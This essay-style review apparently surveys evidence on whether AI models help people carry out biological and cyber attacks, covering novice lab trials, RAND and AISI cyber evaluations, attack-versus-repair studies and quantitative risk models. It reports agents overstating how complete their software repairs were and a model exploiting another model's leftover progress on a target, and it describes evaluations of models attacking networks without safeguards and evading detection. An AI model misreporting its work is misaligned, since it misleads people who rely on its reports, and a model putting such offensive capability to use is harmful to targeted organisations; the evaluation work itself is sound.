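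The wrong plans came at least partly from the models. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but didn't reach a correct request any faster. Experts who tested Mythos Preview in 2026 found that it presented speculative ideas as confidently as established steps and elaborated on users' mistaken assumptions without flagging them. Experts can catch some of these problems, which novices usually miss.

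Poor prompting is harder to separate from wrong advice, because a vague question makes a wrong answer more likely. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone outperformed novices with AI assistance, which is further evidence that people missed useful help the models could have given. Experts may miss less of it, since Mythos Preview by itself averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 of the biologists who used it.

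Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells, which they take as evidence against a simple effect of use. This evidence is weak because the interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, is compatible with a large benefit, and because people who were struggling may have asked the models more questions. The change in participants' beliefs is more telling. During the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

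All three explanations are probably true of different parts of the work. In assembling DNA, bad plans account for 27 of the 44 failures (61%) that people had attributed to bench work. Bad plans can't explain the low success rate in producing the virus, because the organisers supplied the DNA for that task. Hands-on skill, the choice of other materials and lack of time are more likely explanations. Even if better advice had doubled the number of people who completed all three core tasks with AI, from four to eight, the result would still not have been statistically significant.

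Some of these explanations are likely to hold longer than others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, but only a new trial can measure it, because a novice who gets a correct answer still has to believe it, follow it and know what to ask next.

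Hands-on skill may not be a lasting barrier either. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that only diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the foundational skills.

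As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite the large numbers of people who have learned these skills, including US universities' 131,500 biology graduates in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. But most of these people had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. Active Site's participants had no teachers, and after eight weeks about 94% had not completed three tasks with a comparatively easy virus. Jia and colleagues argue persuasively that a novice can learn each basic skill, but the trial is a reminder that someone can learn the separate skills and still fail to complete the whole sequence.

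### How often to run trials, and what they cost

The models in Active Site's trial are well over a year old, and the data were already six months old when Hong and colleagues published them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discusses this problem in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for such a trial. Developers launched four new leading models while Active Site's trial was running.

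Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models, rather than a trial before every release. Companies would keep running quick benchmarks on every new model and use the trials to learn what the benchmark scores mean for people in a laboratory.

Money is a smaller obstacle than people tend to assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at roughly $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on new models, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out danger once models beat the experts, often within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

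Skilled staff are harder to find. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. A second trial should go faster, but trials with experts would be even harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

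Between trials, developers can use tests that are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find where people get stuck, then turning those moments into benchmarks that evaluators can run on any model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real results. Turner reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 also includes a test in which the model tries to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. Such tests could catch the kind of wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found, but they can't replace a trial because they don't involve novices.

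Righetti accepts that a trial may also understate the danger. Participants may need months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. His schedule also relies on the company being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds more uplift than expected. A company can do this for a model it runs on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

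Safeguards also take months to develop. Righetti wants companies to build them before a trial shows that they are needed, and to think in advance about what result should trigger their use. As an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find, he mentions an uplift of 15 percentage points. If novices without AI again succeed 6.6% of the time, a repeat trial of the same size would have about an 85% chance of detecting an uplift that large.

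## Testing whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens on computers, so a model with the right tools can do the work itself, whereas people have to carry out a model's laboratory instructions by hand. In 2026, the research institute RAND published two studies of the same hacking challenges four weeks apart. In the first, people with AI chatbots did little better than people without AI, but in the second, AI agents solved every challenge.

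### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack on a practice system. The AI group had leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They used these models as chatbots, so they had to act on the advice themselves.

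Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

With groups this small, that doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that AI raised their success rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% margin of error on that 18-point gain would be about 21 points. The novices' gain was only 13 points larger than the technical participants' gain, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

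Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports similar results from NeuroGrid, a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. But teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

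Aguirre and colleagues also found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, the comparison understates how much time AI saved.

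### What "onboarding" uplift means

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve people's chances at every step.

Suppose a chain has five steps, and a novice passes the first step 40% of the time and each later step 80% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or 16%. If AI raises the chance of passing the first step to 80%, the chance of finishing doubles to 33%. If the later steps are harder, and a novice passes each only 20% of the time, the same help with the first step doubles the chance of finishing from 0.06% to 0.13%, a difference that a trial with 157 people could not detect. This may be why the gain for novices appeared on the easiest chain and not on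 the harder ones.

Onboarding uplift could increase the number of attackers, because people who would have given up at the start keep going. Execution uplift would also make existing attackers more successful. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

### The retest with agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs and commands instead of only giving advice. They used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

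| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| Tool | Chatbot | Agent that can run commands |
| Who did the work | Participants, with up to eight hours for the harder challenges | The agent, with little guidance |
| Result | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each |
| Cost of using the models | – | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

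Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is an inference, since no novices took part in the retest, but it is reasonable because the prompts were simple. Some non-technical people may still struggle to install the software, though a chatbot can help them with that.

In one flawed run, a model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The leftover progress also made the second model's task easier than the first's, so evaluators should reset their targets between runs. The flaw probably doesn't change the overall result, because the first model made that progress without such help.

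The security company Forescout also repeated an earlier test using agents instead of chatbots. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that Forescout found some public models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities without elaborate prompting. But false alarms remained common, and only a few models handled the harder tasks well, so RAND's result for two Claude models may not hold for every model on sale.

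### People with AI against AI alone

RAND changed the models and the tool at the same time, so its two studies can't show how much each contributed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison. It studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university hacking competition, who could use an AI assistant during the event. It also tested autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, which the organisers had written for the event so that nobody could look up the answers.

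The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It cost $96 and used about a fifth of the running time. As the competition went on, human teams increasingly handed whole tasks to their AI assistant, but they often gave it vague instructions or left out details it needed. The agents avoided this problem because they chose their own next steps and tools.

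Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of four agent designs and three Claude models. Every design did poorly with the weaker models, but with stronger models, agents did best if they could plan over many steps and use interactive tools. The second-place finish was the result of the best of the 12 combinations, so it overstates what a typical agent would achieve. The human competitors were also fairly inexperienced. Most of the study's participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a competition.

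Experience with both AI and hacking mattered. Some participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI scored competitively, while others with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial that groups people only as technical novices or experts could miss this difference. Some beginners also used the assistant as a tutor and then solved challenges they couldn't have approached otherwise, which fits RAND's description of onboarding.

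Testing an AI model alone tells us most about a dangerous-capability claim when the model succeeds. If an agent can complete an attack from a simple request, a novice with access to it needs hardly any skill, and evaluators don't need to wait for a trial with people. If the agent fails, a person might still succeed with its help by supplying the one step it can't do. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for agents but manageable for people, and vice versa, so a person and an agent together may do better than either alone. Evaluators therefore need tests with people, including skilled ones, to support a claim that a model is safe, even if the model fails on its own.

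### How long a result stays valid

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, but agents available in April could already solve the challenges. The trial's finding still held for people using 2025 chatbots, though it was no longer a good guide to what a novice could do with the AI available by then. An uplift result applies to a particular model, tool and date, so anyone who cites it should give all three.

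Researchers have tried to measure how quickly such results become outdated. They use a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models then far exceeded the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate by Lyptus Research that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

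If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of

2^(t ÷ d)

in t months. About nine months passed between August 2025, the date of the models in RAND's trial, and its publication. Over nine months, the horizon would grow threefold at Lyptus Research's rate and almost fourfold at AISI's. This does not mean that novices get three or four times as much help, but it suggests that a finding of little uplift may be good for only a few months. A finding of large uplift usually lasts longer, because models rarely lose abilities, though it can also go out of date if defenders fix the weaknesses.

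A new version of an existing model can be reason enough to retest, just as a new model is. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the later version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

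A developer should also retest when a tool gives the model new ways to act, as Claude Code did, or when attackers can afford to run the model for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds that performance rose with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. The developer should also retest when safeguards are weakened, because refusals slowed some participants in RAND's trial.

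Developers can keep the challenges from the last trial private and run an agent on them whenever one of these things changes, instead of holding a new trial with people every time. Running an agent this way cost RAND less than $20. If the agent completes a chain that people failed, the developer should stop citing the old trial as reassurance. If the agent gets further than before but still fails, a new trial could show whether people can supply what the agent lacks.

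### Simulated networks without defenders

RAND's challenges were much easier than breaking into a large company. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete many steps across several machines. The range that Mythos Preview completed in April, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved all of RAND's challenges, completed an average of only 16 of those steps.

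Even this range was easier to attack than many real networks. It had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five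 hours*).

The tests used versions without the usual cyber safeguards, and gave the models a goal but no further help:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. All the runs were on one network, so the interval doesn't apply to networks in general.

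The headline figure of five hours comes from the model's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared this figure with the five months people had spent building the range, but that compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to make it.

The models also had some advantages that an attacker might not. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no human or AI to respond to incidents. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also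 less to search through.

The result is strong evidence that these models can carry out a long attack without help and find their own way into a network, but much weaker evidence that they could stay hidden from a competent security team. In the next version of the test, AISI plans to measure separately how models do when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the early access mattered.

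The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the earlier model. Despite its 94% on Irregular's simulated attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had no success against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Irregular and AISI used different targets, and Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended.

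AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person might notice when a model was about to trigger an alarm, or steer it away from a dead end, so the results for the models alone could understate what a person and a model could do together.

### What defenders gain

The studies so far measure attacks and leave out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI tried several models on a test copy of its own systems, with its usual detection tools, and reported that every model found problems worth fixing.

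In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested attack and repair on the same software flaws and wanted to avoid contamination from published solutions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a public benchmark of software exploits but 39% on a version built from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. Contamination may explain the gap, although the newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder.

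Heldt and colleagues therefore used five nonpublic software environments. Four contained flaws that they had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant they had constructed. An attacking agent had to exploit the flaw, while a repairing agent had to fix it without breaking the software. Seven combinations of model and tool received these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Environment | Attack | Repair |
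|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because the two tasks have different scoring rules, and the researchers chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. Which score was higher also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 on attack and 0.23 on repair.

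A larger comparison, using 209 publicly known flaws, also gave mixed results. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 against 161, but that difference could be due to chance. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than exploitation scores in both environments. These results don't show whether AI favours attackers in general.

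A repair that stops one attack may still leave the software open to another. After a defending agent had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), though some of these checks were of unfinished repairs. In a separate set of 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded, the attacker won 115. That figure overstates how hard repair is, because the attacker could read the repair and also won if the repair broke the software. The rounds also built on one another, so they are not 117 independent trials.

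Agents also often overstated how complete their repairs were. On the nonpublic tasks, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents reported as complete received less than full marks. A company that installed such a repair without further testing could wrongly believe it was safe.

Attackers also risk less from mistakes than defenders do. A failed attack may waste only a little computing time, while a bad repair can shut down a hospital's or a bank's software. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since June, so defenders were clearly making some progress.

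To measure the net effect, researchers would have to vary whether each side has AI. The attackers' success rates might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 8% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 22% |

A trial that gave AI only to attackers would find that their success rate rose by 30 percentage points. If defenders also had AI, the rate would rise by only 2 points. The larger figure would still matter for organisations that can't afford AI for defence or are slow to adopt it.

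Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests are more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a simpler design, in which autonomous agents attack and defend at the same time while keeping their own services running. This provides active defenders without recruiting a security team, but it can't show how well a human team would do against the same agents.

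## Estimating harm from capability with a risk model

Even a trial that measured exactly how much an AI model helps people would leave the second link open. The harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how much damage they do when they succeed. A risk model is a calculation that combines these estimates. The simplest version multiplies four of them:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

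Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 1% chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certainty of $100 million in damage.

Suppose 200 criminal gangs each attack five companies a year, and AI doubles their success rate. All the numbers in this table are made up:

| | Actors | Attempts each | Success | Damage per success | Expected annual harm |
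|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 5 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| AI doubles success | 200 | 5 | 4% | $500,000 | $20 million |
| AI doubles success and triples the number of gangs | 600 | 5 | 4% | $500,000 | $60 million |

The last row assumes that the 400 new gangs are as capable as the old ones. If they succeed only 1% of the time and can only hit small firms, at $100,000 per success, they add $2 million, for a total of $22 million. A developer might learn from an evaluation that the success rate doubles, but not whether the harm will be $20 million, $22 million or $60 million, because that depends on who else decides to become a criminal.

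Errors also multiply. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine (3 to the power of √4). At best, such a calculation usually gives the right order of magnitude.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a much more detailed version in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

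They argue for using numbers mainly because people can find out when a number is wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage, but if a developer predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, reviewers can look for the faulty estimate. With numbers, regulators can also set limits on the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft.

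The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The nine cyber scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to leading states spying on each other.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and break the probability of success down into the stages of the attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines.
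3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past cases and industry data.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. SaferAI looked at more than 20 benchmarks and picked two: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task.
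6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, which gives a spread of possible annual damage.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the one before. Small improvements at every stage therefore compound. If an attack has six stages and the attacker has a 70% chance of completing each, 12% of attacks succeed. Raising the chance to 80% at every stage increases that to 26%, while raising it at only one stage increases it to 13%.

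No data connect a benchmark score with a quantity such as the number of ransomware gangs, so the results depend on the experts' judgement. Getting numerical estimates from experts in a structured way is called expert elicitation. The nuclear industry has long used it for accidents too rare to count. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

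With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, one scenario requires 50 such estimates from each expert. SaferAI had the resources to do this for only one of the nine scenarios, in which a well-organised criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. For the other eight, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

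### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at writing personal emails and collecting information about victims. Murray and colleagues had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this result doesn't show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack.

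SaferAI also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, and it was much higher again. These estimates are probably closer to the present situation than the ones labelled "current", because AI agents have improved so much since SaferAI last ran its simulations in October 2025.

None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected gangs that attacked more often to attract police attention. There was no clear sign that AI helped low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones.

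In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but part of the reduction comes from the statistics. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution with the average

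μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 1,500. The average is 400. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps slightly might answer with 150, 220 and 290, which has an average of 220. The most likely value has gone up by 10%, but the average has gone down by 45%, only because the expert left out the unlikely high values. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

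### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts only on the ransomware scenario for small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

The close agreement on probabilities is only limited reassurance, because three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, and errors in them multiply. If each is underestimated by 70%, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of what it should be. That is the extreme case, but the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk did differ by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

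Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, especially for harder benchmark tasks. One gave a value only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but not all did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI model.

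Murray and colleagues give several reasons not to base decisions on the exact numbers. Using simulated experts is still experimental. The baseline data are poor because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The calculations assume that attackers can get around any safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They also handle rare, enormous losses badly and can't handle new kinds of attack, since any increase from a baseline of zero is infinite.

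They think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. This is reasonable for comparing levels of AI capability within the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated. Comparisons between scenarios are weaker, since a scenario can look safe just because a simulated expert gave narrow ranges.

### Updating an estimate as evidence comes in

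SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has probabilities for every combination of values its inputs can take. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable. They object that many of the developers' current thresholds rely on capability alone and have little connection to empirical evidence. A network could combine benchmark scores, expert testing and information about real threats, and developers could update it as new evidence appeared.

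The updating follows Bayes' rule, which also gives the predictive value of a genetic test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its AI model would at least double the success of phishing emails. It runs a test with volunteers, and the result is one that it would see 80% of the time if this were true and 20% of the time if it weren't. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

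If a harmless model would produce the same result 50% of the time, the probability rises only to 41%. A saturated benchmark is nearly useless for estimating risk for the same reason, because a high score is about equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example and don't propose a specific threshold. The arithmetic would help a developer be consistent, but someone still has to supply the 80% and the 20%, and for most attacks those would be guesses. SaferAI's networks are also too simple for much of this analysis, because they give the overall chance that an attack succeeds but can't show how success at one stage changes the chance of success at any other.

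### A model built around one bottleneck

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is narrower and covers only worms that damage data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The two worst examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, both date from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

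They argue that developing an "elite exploit" is much harder than the rest of the work of making such a worm. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives the attacker at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

The history supports them. Hobbyists and individual hackers released many worms before 2005, then largely stopped as email filters and software updates improved. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other states had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Commercial brokers pay $1 million to $9 million for such an exploit, which also suggests that few people can make one.

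The calculation divides attackers into five classes. For each class i, it multiplies capability (the probability that the class can launch a major worm) by willingness (the probability that at least one member would do so if able), which gives a probability of attack, pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying P by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm. In this illustration the numbers of attackers are survey estimates, but the probabilities are made up:

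| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Chance of attack without AI help | Chance with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 0% | 30% |
| Criminal groups | 100–1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| States such as Iran and North Korea | 10–50 | 5% | 5% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 5% | 5% |
| At least one attack | | 11.6% | 38.1% |

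If a worm does $10 billion in damage, AI raises the expected annual loss from about $1.2 billion to $3.8 billion. Nearly all of the increase comes from one cell in the table, so anyone who doubts the result can challenge the estimate in that cell.

Willingness is harder to estimate than this suggests, because it depends on the size of the class. If one professional hacker in 10,000 would release a worm, the chance that at least one would do so is 63% among 10,000 hackers and almost 100% among 100,000. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to estimate the number of attackers separately.

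They defined the capability as a result that a trial could produce: with the best AI models, 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone can develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. They then estimated the risk themselves and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey had 21 respondents in mid-2025 and 17 around the turn of the year.

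The calculation gave an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. The estimates of the two researchers, the experts and the superforecasters were mostly within a factor of ten of one another, partly because Halstead and Righetti supplied everyone's damage figures, which ranged from $1 billion to $150 billion per worm. The groups disagreed substantially about which attackers the danger would come from. That disagreement matters to a developer because checking customers' identities may stop an individual hacker but probably won't stop a state.

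The survey is already out of date in one respect. The median expert expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2031 or 2032, depending on the part of the report, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview then did so 181 times. It also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that had every feature of an elite exploit except that too few computers run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti now find it difficult to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach their level.

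A bigger problem for the risk model would be a worm that doesn't need an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that can rewrite themselves after release. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) describes a prototype in which an AI model searches each new machine for any weakness. The security specialist Gary McGraw told the magazine that even smaller, downloadable models are now good enough for this. Many ordinary flaws might then substitute for one extraordinary flaw, and a developer that tested only for elite exploits would miss the danger.

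### From a laboratory trial to the risk of an outbreak

For biology there is no usable record of attacks to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people how the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices would change their estimates of the risk. Parry and colleagues had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists among their 77 respondents, and the groups' forecasts of the trial differed:

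| | Complete all three core tasks, internet only | Complete all three core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have done worst because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. If so, risk models that take their numbers from specialists could contain the same error.

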